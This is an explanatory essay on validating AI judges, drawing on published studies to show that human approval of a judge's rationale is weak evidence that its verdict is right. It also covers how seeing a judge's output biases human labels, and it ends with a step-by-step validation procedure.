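
Close comparisons matter much more when a developer ranks similar systems. Zhao and colleagues set up a small tournament that included two systems with the same answers, one with citations and one without. GPT-5.5 gave the system with citations 98 out of 100 and the one without 67. When it compared the standard records instead, both scored 83.

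## Does approval separate right verdicts from wrong ones?

An unfaithful rationale could still help a reader if judges argued noticeably worse for wrong verdicts than for right ones. An example from Zheng and colleagues suggests they may not. GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan and chose whichever came first, each time calling it more detailed. When it chose answer A, it noted that only A covered dress code and language. When it chose answer B, it mentioned B's advice on titles, eye contact and communication styles.

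A reader who saw only one of these rationales could reasonably approve it. The specific points are true, since each answer covers things that the other leaves out. GPT-4 also wrote that each winner covered a wider range of topics, which can't be true of both. Each answer has seven bullet points, and five of them cover the same ground. The two verdicts conflict, so at most one is right, and approval from a reader who would approve either rationale doesn't show which.

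Zheng and colleagues measured how often a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 MT-Bench questions twice, then asked judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of the pairs, favoured the first answer in 30%, and favoured the second in 5%. These pairs were unusually hard to judge because the answers were so similar that people sometimes could not tell them apart either. To correct for the effect of order, the researchers counted conflicting verdicts as a tie, which does not require anybody to read a rationale.

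The bookshop example is different because the mistake is in the rationale itself, where GPT-4 added 100, 90 and 90 and got 295. GPT-4 got the right total when it solved the problem separately, so the wrong answers it was judging had apparently misled it.

Other mistakes take more work to find. In one puzzle, oranges cost more than apples but less than bananas, and the question is whether bananas cost more than both. They do, but both answers said this was false. GPT-4 called both accurate and preferred the second for explaining the "contradiction" more clearly. GPT-4 showed no working, so a reader has to solve the puzzle to see that there is no contradiction.

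Whether reviewers read the answers also matters. Zheng and colleagues padded an answer about molecular biology by repeating two definitions in different words. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version, citing its more comprehensive explanation. That reason sounds good on its own, and a reviewer would have to read the answer to see the repetition.

### The ratio of the two approval rates

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a judge's verdicts are right, and that people approve 90% of the rationales for right verdicts and 75% of those for wrong ones. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 800 are right, and people approve the rationales for 720 of them. The other 200 are wrong, and people approve the rationales for 150 of them. Of the 870 verdicts with approved rationales, 720, or about 83%, are right, so approval raises the chance that a verdict is right by only about three percentage points.

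Rejection is not very informative either. People reject 130 rationales, and 80 of those belong to right verdicts, so a developer who discarded every verdict with a rejected rationale would mostly discard right ones.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds. Let *a* be the approval rate for right verdicts and *b* the approval rate for wrong ones. Then

odds of a right verdict after approval = odds before approval × (*a* / *b*).

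In the example, the odds start at 4 to 1. Multiplying them by the ratio, 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, gives 4.8 to 1, or 83%. The ratio of the two rates therefore determines how much approval changes the odds, and a high approval rate does not guarantee a high ratio. In the table, the judge's accuracy stays at 80% and only the reviewers change.

| Approve if right | Approve if wrong | Ratio | Overall approval | Approved verdicts that are right |
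|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 87% | 83% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 81% | 89% |
| 40% | 4% | 10 | 33% | 98% |

The reviewers in the last row are so strict that they reject most right verdicts, yet their approval is by far the best evidence that a verdict is right. A developer who ranked the four groups by overall approval alone would put them in exactly the reverse order.

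Overall approval is also a poor measure of a judge's accuracy. If *q* is the share of verdicts that are right, the overall approval rate is

*m* = *b* + *q*(*a* − *b*) = 0.75 + 0.15*q*.

If the judge's accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, approval would fall only from 87% to 82.5%. A judge that was always wrong would still get 75% approval. With 100 rationales, the 95% confidence interval around 87% runs from about 79% to 92%, so a developer could easily miss the fall. The developer would need roughly 1,000 rationales from each judge to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

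A developer who knew *a* and *b* could solve the equation for *q*, but dividing by 0.15 turns each percentage point of error in the approval rate into almost seven points of error in the accuracy estimate. The values of *a* and *b* can also differ between judges. If a judge were right only half the time but wrote so persuasively that people approved 90% of its rationales whether the verdict was right or wrong, it would get a higher approval rate than the more accurate judge in the example.

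### Evidence on the two rates

No published study appears to report how often people approve AI judges' rationales separately for right and wrong verdicts. The MT-Bench follow-up comes close, since its 75% is an approval rate for wrong verdicts if the labellers' votes were right. It gives no matching rate for right verdicts.

Recent validation studies also do not show whether people approve explanations of right verdicts more often than explanations of wrong ones. In *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a small Llama model to score how badly other models' answers departed from their sources. Human validators called 90% of its explanations correct and comprehensive for one type of error and 95% for another. There were 20 cases of each type, so validators rejected about three explanations, too few to show whether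 they rejected the right ones. An expert also scored 50 answers independently, and 45 of those scores were within ten points of the judge's on a scale of 0 to 100. The paper does not report whether validators approved fewer explanations where the judge's score was off.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) relied more heavily on approval. Two experts in shipping dangerous goods reviewed the same 100 scores from an AI judge, along with its explanations, without grading the answers themselves. They accepted 74% and 71% of the scores, and called 73% and 78% of the explanations precise. But they often disagreed about which explanations were precise. They gave the same rating to only 66 of the 100, when chance alone would have produced about 61 (kappa 0.12). They agreed much more about the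 scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. Thomas and colleagues treat the approval rates as support for the judge's reliability, but the two experts would have given a developer different lists of explanations to trust.

Mikhailov and colleagues compare rationales for right and wrong verdicts, though they tested coherence instead of approval. Readers could infer the verdict from the rationale alone about as often when it was right (84.7%) as when it was wrong (86.6%). They rarely noticed reasoning that contradicted its own conclusion (1.8% of rationales). A reviewer who approves any coherent rationale would therefore approve both kinds about equally often. Chehbouni and colleagues similarly argue that the output of language models in general often looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong.

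### Explanations of right and wrong AI answers

The evidence about AI answers is better than the evidence about verdicts. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people an AI's answers to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. Each saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Each group had 25 people.

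Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, which is close to asking whether they approved of the explanation. The paper does not report these ratings separately for right and wrong answers, so the last two columns show a split calculated from its other figures.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful, right answers | Rated helpful, wrong answers |
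|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | – | – |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% | 84% | 82% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 62% | 51% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 66% | 62% |

An argument for the answer is the closest match to a judge's rationale. People who read such an argument accepted right answers about 1.3 times as often as wrong ones, compared with 1.1 times for people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. That seems a little harsh, since acceptance rose by 14 percentage points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones, though both changes are uncertain because the groups were small. Still, a ratio of 1.3 is weak. If 80% of a judge's verdicts were right, about 84% of the verdicts people approved would be right.

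Ratings of the explanation separated right answers from wrong ones even less well. People found the explanation helpful about as often when it defended a wrong answer as when it defended a right one. With about 100 ratings for right answers and 100 for wrong ones, the true gap could be ten points in either direction, but there is no sign of a large one. Participants seem to have learnt more about the AI's answers by deciding whether each one was correct than by rating the explanation, and an approval check involves only something like the rating.

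Reviewers who know the subject should do better. Among people who read an argument for the answer, 51% of judgements were correct on problems they said they could not solve, 61% on problems they thought they might solve with more time, and 77% on problems they said they knew. These groups are small, but the pattern fits the idea that people need some knowledge of their own to catch a bad argument.

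The kind of question matters too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI. People who saw the AI's answers with explanations agreed with 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% for people who saw only the answers. Explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check the argument, but people still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that explanations made people rely more on correct and incorrect answers alike.

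### Arguments for wrong answers and against right ones

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people resist bad arguments about everyday life, where they need no special training. They used 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense. For each question, they took the correct answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for the correct answer, the bedroom, by saying that it is private and quiet, and against it by saying that many people share one.

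The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people saw no argument. The table gives the averages.

| Argument shown | Social, correct | Social, wrong | General, correct | General, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
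| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.46 points. Opposing arguments lowered the ratings of correct answers by 1.39 points on the social questions and 1.08 on the general ones. The second effect was much larger partly because correct answers started with high ratings and had more room to drop.

A pairwise judge usually praises the winner and criticises the loser. When its verdict is wrong, readers get an argument for the worse answer and another against the better one. On the social questions, correct answers averaged almost 1.8 points higher than wrong ones when neither came with an argument. That lead disappeared when wrong answers had a supporting argument and correct answers had an opposing one, with wrong answers averaging 2.81 and correct answers 2.72. The 0.09 difference could easily be chance, and nobody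 in the study compared two answers side by side.

Supporting arguments also unexpectedly lowered the ratings of correct answers, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others to say no more than they need to. If someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, a reader may infer that it is only plausible, and not very likely. The drop could also have occurred because the two sets of ratings came from different groups of people at different times. In contrast, the 17 language models that rated the same material gave correct answers higher ratings, on average, with a supporting argument than without one.

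Whatever the cause, support narrowed the gap between the average ratings of right and wrong answers, from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general ones. A developer who hopes that reading rationales will help people spot wrong verdicts needs that gap to widen.

Unlike in an approval check, people in the study rated the answers rather than the arguments, and GPT-4o argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, whereas a judge picks its own side. GPT-4o's arguments for a side it would not have chosen might be less convincing than the arguments a judge gives for its own wrong verdicts. They might also be more convincing, because the researchers picked GPT-4o for having the arguments people liked best. Many of the questions also have no strictly right answer, so a good argument can reasonably move a rating a little.

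Using AI models as reviewers would not avoid the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) describes an experiment on AI judges that work with images and text. The researchers changed only the explanations shown with the answers, and plausible explanations swayed the judges' verdicts.

### What people reward in a rationale

Approval would separate right verdicts from wrong ones well if people approved rationales only for being true. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied what people reward in practice, using existing human votes between pairs of step-by-step answers. The votes came from MT-Bench and from 1,367 mathematics and logic questions on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Three AI models scored the answers on 12 qualities, and three of the researchers scored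 a sample. The team trained a statistical model to predict the votes from these scores and estimated how much each quality contributed.

Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors. Li, Ganti and colleagues scored plausibility separately from correctness. They list the five most influential qualities for each of eight combinations of dataset and scorer. Correctness is in all eight lists, completeness in seven, plausibility in five and faithfulness in only one.

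The result for correctness supports approval checks, because it suggests that people notice whether the reasoning is right. But a wrong rationale can benefit as much as a right one from sounding plausible or from looking complete, as with the padded biology answer. The correctness and plausibility scores may also overlap, since a scorer who can't verify a step may mark it correct because it sounds right.

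These rationales were solutions to problems, not a judge's reasons for preferring one answer to another. Mathematical steps are also unusually easy for readers to check. Correctness may affect approval less when people review an essay's grade, because they have fewer ways to test whether the grade is right.

### True reasons for wrong verdicts

Even a reviewer who approved only true reasons would approve some wrong verdicts, because a judge can name a real error in one answer and miss a worse error in the other answer.

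Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied a similar problem in explanations of why an application was refused. In one case, a family applied for public housing with savings above the limit and while owning a home, either of which was enough for a refusal. An AI model correctly explained that the savings were too high. If the family had reduced its savings and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

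The study covered 20 language models and seven sets of rules, and measured whether explanations that cited a true reason for a refusal were also the ones that would help the applicant. Results are given as the probability that a randomly chosen helpful explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen unhelpful one, where 0.5 is chance. Checking that the explanation cited a true reason separated helpful explanations from unhelpful ones very well when the refusal had only one reason (0.93, for the smaller open models), but no better than chance when it had several (0.49, for all 20 models).

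Arunkumar V also asked AI judges to review the explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation. A strong judge could pick out the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Human reviewers might behave differently, but the usual approval question, whether a rationale is reasonable, resembles the first one.

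## How seeing the judge's output changes human labels

A reviewer who rates a rationale can usually see the judge's verdict, which may change the reviewer's own opinion of the answer. The MT-Bench follow-up found a hint of this, as a third of the labellers who had disagreed with GPT-4 were willing to switch after reading its explanation. It could not show whether they had noticed a mistake or deferred to GPT-4. Some later experiments can distinguish the two because they also include people who did the same work without AI help.

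### Anchoring and automation bias

Suppose a teacher would normally give an essay 8 out of 10, but first sees an AI judge's score of 5. The teacher may start from the 5, find reasons to go higher, and stop at 6 or 7. This pull toward a value already seen is called anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, note that it is especially strong when the first value is plausible, as a competent judge's scores usually are. A 5 from a colleague could have the same effect.

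Automation bias depends on trust in the AI judge. A teacher who assumes that the judge has already checked the essay may read it quickly and miss a strong argument that the judge also missed.

Researchers can partly separate these biases by changing only the stated source of a suggestion. If people shift their labels as far toward a grade attributed to a colleague as toward the same grade attributed to an AI, special trust in machines can't explain the shift.

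An approval check hides either bias, because a teacher can call the judge's 5 reasonable without ever writing down a 7 or an 8.

### Telling deference from correction

When a reviewer moves a label toward the judge's verdict, the new label alone doesn't show whether they accepted a valid correction or deferred to the judge.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need items with known answers and a comparison group that labels the same items unaided. Some of the judge's verdicts must also be wrong, because deference and correction have the same effect wherever the judge is right. For labels with two options, let *u* be the accuracy of unaided people and *a* the accuracy of people who saw the judge's output. Then

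share of mistakes corrected, where the judge is right = (*a* − *u*) / (1 − *u*), and

share of right labels spoiled, where the judge is wrong = (*u* − *a*) / *u*.

When a judge disagrees with them, people who defer blindly change their label equally often whether it was right or wrong, so the share of wrong labels corrected equals the share of right labels spoiled. If people change a label only when the judge shows them a real mistake, the share of right labels spoiled is zero.

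Deferring to the judge can be sensible. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that people rely on an AI appropriately when they follow whichever party is more likely to be right, even if the AI turns out to be wrong in a particular case. By that standard, a labeller who is right 75% of the time should often accept the verdicts of a judge that is right 88% of the time. The labels would become more accurate, but they would be useless for testing the judge because many would simply repeat its verdicts.

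### Suggested labels and measured accuracy

Schroeder and colleagues recruited 410 people online for an experiment on how suggestions affect labels. The main task used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people read each excerpt and chose any of 20 labels that applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". The researchers accepted a label if at least three of the five chose it.

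A control group worked without help. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, with no reasons given, in one of three forms: a list below the excerpt, the same list with a note that it came from AI, or highlighting on the answer form.

In the control group, the majority chose about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested, compared with 81–87% in the groups that saw the suggestions. The note about AI made little difference, so special trust in machines probably was not the main cause, although people who saw only "Suggested tags" may have guessed that software had produced them. All five people chose only 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked unaided, but 38% when the form highlighted them.

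The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the human labels, as a developer would when validating a judge. They used F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as a list. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw its suggestions instead of GPT-4's.

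The suggestions could also have changed the conclusions of a study that used the labels. Unaided people found 4 excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

A developer would have seen no warning signs in people's behaviour. People failed simple check questions no more often with suggestions than without. Those shown the plain list spent longer on each excerpt than the control group (78 seconds compared with 54), though part of the increase may come from an extra question about the suggestions. In the New York task, people who had help felt they understood the work better and were more confident in their answers.

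Some of the shift may have been correction, since a person choosing among 20 labels can easily forget one that applies, and a suggestion would remind them. The task is subjective and has no answer key, so the rise in F1 does not show how much of the shift was deference. Scoring GPT-4 against the labels of people who had seen Llama's suggestions could help separate the two. GPT-4's score should also rise if the suggestions mainly reminded people of labels they had overlooked. If people mainly copied Llama, it should rise only as far as the two models agree, and their F1 against each other was just 0.62.

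### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority rating as the correct answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They took the most common verdict and measured confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with it.

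The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

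The researchers then tested whether people would do even better on the 280 difficult sentences if they saw some of the AI's work. They compared an unaided group with nine groups that each received a different form of help, ranging from search results alone to the AI's full output with its confidence. Each group had about 70 people. Only search results with selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy.

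| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

These figures are averages for individuals, so the 71.3% in the first row matches the earlier majority-vote figure only by coincidence. The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row.

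People who saw the reasoning and verdict made far fewer mistakes where the AI was right and far more where it was wrong. By the formulas for correction and deference, seeing the output corrected about half of the mistakes people would otherwise have made, and made wrong about a quarter of the labels they would otherwise have got right. People were therefore not copying the AI blindly, but many accepted its wrong verdicts. The comparison is rough because the sentences the AI got wrong were also harder for people.

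People still over-relied on the AI when its confidence was added to the full output, and when they saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. When they saw only the verdict or only the reasoning, they again did somewhat worse where the AI was wrong, but those drops could be due to chance. An approval check normally shows people a verdict and reasoning together, the combination that misled participants most. Participants were misled even though they had read several warnings that the AI's output might be wrong.

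The quotations probably helped because people could use them even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. The researchers also showed people two opposing outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance, but people did no better than they did unaided.

Suppose a developer had used these people's labels to measure the AI rater's accuracy on the 280 sentences, which was actually 60.5%. Unaided labels would have put it at about 58%, labels from people who saw the rater's quotations and search results at about 62%, and labels from people who also saw its reasoning and verdict at about 74%. Yet the labels in that last group were slightly more accurate than the unaided ones. Showing people the rater's output can therefore improve their labels and still make them a worse test of the rater. All three estimates may be a little high,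 because they treat every wrong label as agreement with the rater and the study counted "Can't confidently assess" as wrong.

### Practice and payment

Jain and colleagues then collected more labels from people who saw the search results and quotations. When they used these people's majority vote for the 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no such help.

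Some of that gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with about 470 people per group, unaided individuals were right 74.1% of the time on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy overall, and adding search results and quotations raised accuracy only to 90.5%.

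The practised raters no longer gained significantly from the quotations, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence now lowered their individual accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Because they were more skilled, they made fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, but they still followed the AI's mistakes.

Paying people for accuracy did not solve the problem either. The researchers offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, unaided people's accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people offered the same bonus.

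### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Earlier research had found similar over-reliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or answer questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so copying it would not be the best strategy.

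On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer. Across the three tasks, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, because they tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

On the book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer caught more of its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that those mistakes were easy to see, so participants learned to distrust the AI. The more recent experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* also found that explanations helped people correct wrong answers to law school admission questions.

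Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make a decision only as far as it lets them check the answer, which fits many of these results. Their main example is a maze, where finding a way out can take a long search, but anyone can follow a marked path and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighted words in a film review don't allow such a quick check. They may all be positive even though the review ends by calling the film terrible, so people still have to read the whole review.

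On this account, an explanation can help with a single decision without being faithful to how the program reached its answer. For example, a valid path through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, even if the program found the exit by some other method.

Fok and Weld also describe a harder version of the maze, in which the AI must pick the closest of three exits. They predict that a marked path to the chosen exit will help little, because the reader still doesn't know how far away the others are. Marked paths to all three should help much more. A rationale for a pairwise verdict often resembles the single path, because a reader who checks it still doesn't know how good the other answer is.

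*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) used mazes to test how much easy checking matters. People chose the true exit from four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

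On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, with 50 squares on each side, it reduced this over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by how people weigh effort against benefit. People can solve a small maze themselves with little effort, so the path saves them almost no work. On a large maze, following the path is much easier than searching for one.

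To reduce over-reliance, the explanation also had to be easy to use. When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. Paying people 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance, though the bonus in the DeepMind study did not.

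The mazes were a favourable test because every wrong explanation contained a visible error, whereas a judge can give true reasons for a wrong verdict. A judge's rationale is also usually in prose, and a reader checking a claim about a long essay has to find the relevant passage, much as people had to trace the written directions through the maze.

The DeepMind results partly fit this account. A quotation from a reliable source lets a reader check a claim without repeating the search, but people took longer overall with every form of help. The AI's reasoning, which cited the same quotations, also misled people when it came with a verdict. Making claims easy to check may therefore not be enough if the output also gives people a conclusion they can accept without checking.

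### Does expertise protect markers?

Most of these participants were not experts, and experienced markers might be harder to sway. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with 12 people who had teaching experience. Each scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria without seeing the AI judge's output. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the judge's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the originals. Of these errors, 26 were clear enough to use in the analysis.

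The markers disagreed with only 44% of the planted errors, although their instructions were to "verify, don't copy". They noticed 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors, the largest possible on the scale. They also disagreed with 10% of the sound scores.

These figures nearly supply the missing comparison of how often people approve right and wrong verdicts. The markers passed 90% of sound scores and 56% of planted errors, so a sound score was about 1.6 times as likely to pass. If 80% of a judge's verdicts were right, about 87% of those that passed such a review would be right. Real mistakes might be harder to catch, because the researchers planted only errors that a viewer could confirm from the video.

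The markers seldom changed their own scores, revising 17% after seeing a sound score from the judge and 21% after seeing a planted error. Committing to a score beforehand may have protected them from the judge's influence more than their expertise did. Their agreement with each other still rose from 0.38 to 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't necessarily mean they became more accurate, since all 12 had just read the same output.

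The judge found some real problems that the markers had missed. In a video about cell division, for example, the narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. All 12 markers accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one said they did not know enough to judge it. Teaching experience did not make up for a lack of subject knowledge.

Dong and colleagues' study also shows how one person's exposure to a judge can affect the judge's measured accuracy. A researcher set a final reference score for each item after reading the markers' blind scores, their discussion and the judge's comments. That judge used a Gemini model. The team also tested a version with a GPT model, whose comments the researcher did not use to set the reference scores.

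| Version of the judge | Average error against blind human scores | Average error against the final reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.85 points | 0.55 points |
| GPT | 0.87 points | 1.00 points |

The two versions were about equally accurate when measured against the blind scores. Against the final reference, the version whose comments the researcher had read looked almost twice as accurate as the other. If those comments had only exposed real faults in the videos, the GPT version should have scored better too, unless it had missed those faults. It may have missed some because it saw only sampled frames. Dong and colleagues recognise the problem and treat the blind scores as the main standard for comparing the judge with people.

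A much larger experiment, by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, tested whether teachers correct an AI's grade less than a colleague's. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to PsyPost. Monash University's *AI blind spot* reports that Greek teachers saw the same student work with the same deliberately wrong grade, which some were told came from an AI and others from a fellow teacher.

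When the grade was too harsh, the teachers' revised grades were 22% further from the fair grade if it was labeled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. When it was too generous, the label made no clear difference. Silicon Canals reports that even when the wrong grade carried a colleague's name, the revised grades were still off by an average of 1.38 points in the harsh case and 1.93 in the generous one. Automation bias can therefore explain only part of the error in the harsh case. Anchoring may explain some of the rest, but every teacher saw a wrong grade, so the experiment does not show what they would have given unaided.

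High agreement between experts and an AI is weak evidence on its own that the experts deferred to it. University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* reports that teaching assistants agreed with 88% of a tool's judgements about student essays. The tool may usually have been right, or the assistants may not have looked hard for mistakes. In a randomized trial with 354 students, feedback given with the tool's help led to better revisions than feedback from people alone. This is good evidence that the feedback was useful, but good advice can improve an essay even if some of the judgements behind it are wrong.

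None of these studies compares experts with beginners on the same items, with and without the AI's output, so they do not show how much expertise protects against the AI's errors. They do show that experienced teachers let many wrong grades stand. The AEA RCT Registry's *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* describes a related online experiment on how context and explanations shape schoolteachers' use of the grades or feedback that AI tools suggest.

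## How to validate an AI judge

People who have seen a judge's verdict and reasons on an item can no longer label it independently, so developers have to collect human labels before showing anyone the judge's output.

| Step | Errors it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Sample items from actual use | A judge that does well on test items but badly on the ones it will grade |
| 2. Collect several independent labels per item | Vague criteria, and labels too inconsistent to test anything |
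| 3. Compare the judge with the labels, by direction and subgroup | Mistakes that cancel out in an average |
| 4. Show people the judge's output and record revised labels separately | Human slips, and deference to the judge |
| 5. Use known answers, planted errors, and swapped order and cues | Mistakes that people and the judge share, and verdicts that depend on irrelevant details |
| 6. Have people review reasons for both possible verdicts | Approval that any fluent argument would have won |

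### Choosing items

A judge's measured accuracy depends heavily on which items the developer picks. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo. Staff label short sentences by who might say them, such as a child or a vegetarian, so that each sentence suits the character who speaks it in the app. To save effort, experts relabelled a sample in which a model disagreed with the old labels about twice as often as it agreed. On this sample, the best of four models scored an F1 of 44% for the label "child". On a larger set that was not weighted towards disagreements, F1 for the same label exceeded 70%, though most of that set still had the old labels, which may explain part of the difference.

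Disagreements can help a developer find unclear guidelines. But to estimate how often the judge will be wrong in use, the developer needs a random sample of the cases it will grade.

The sample should also test the labels that the developer will report. The main figures in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) come from labels that each combine several AI decisions. A combined label can be wrong even when most of those decisions are right, so the researchers had four people and two AI models check the combined labels, and reported agreement with each group separately.

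### Collecting independent labels

If each item has only one label, a developer can't tell a judge's mistake from a labeller's. Gao and colleagues had one main annotator for each language, and a senior expert checked some of the work. They list this as a limitation because they could not measure agreement between annotators.

Even specialists who can consult a correct solution often disagree. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected verdicts from three such specialists on each of 1,200 AI answers, mostly to business and finance questions that professionals had written to have one clear answer. All three gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers. The researchers excluded the 14% on which the specialists reached no consensus or mostly chose "Not Sure". That makes sense for a study of correctness, but the judge in a real application will have to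 grade such answers too.

Agreement among human labellers also shows whether their labels can be used to test a judge. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) recommends a chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.2 before testing whether a model can replace human labellers. Below that level, the labellers may agree too little to provide a standard for the judge to match.

### Errors by direction and subgroup

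A judge can get a total right while making many mistakes. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets, 43% of which were hateful. One model, Zephyr, also labelled 43% as hateful, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the others. Another model, Mistral, missed only 5% of the hateful tweets but flagged 60% of the others, so it labelled 75% of all the tweets as hateful.

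A developer should report how often the judge passes bad answers and how often it rejects good ones. It is also useful to break down both rates by topic, answer length, and the model that wrote the answer. Krumdick and colleagues found, for example, that judges passed wrong answers more often when they had written the answers themselves.

### Showing people the judge's output

Duolingo's annotators made their own initial judgements before seeing the model's output. Gao and colleagues chose this order because of evidence that suggestions influence labels, including an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

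The later reveal can still catch human mistakes. The earlier annotators at Duolingo were nearly always right when they applied a label, but for most labels they missed many of the sentences that should have had it, often about half. The model found some of these, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which annotators had not marked as something a vegetarian might say.

The developer should keep first and revised labels separately and use the first to test the judge. The revised labels may be a better answer key for other work, such as scoring a chatbot. Gao and colleagues kept the independent judgements for comparison, but they published a comparison of labels made under old and new guidelines, which does not show how often seeing the model's output changed someone's mind.

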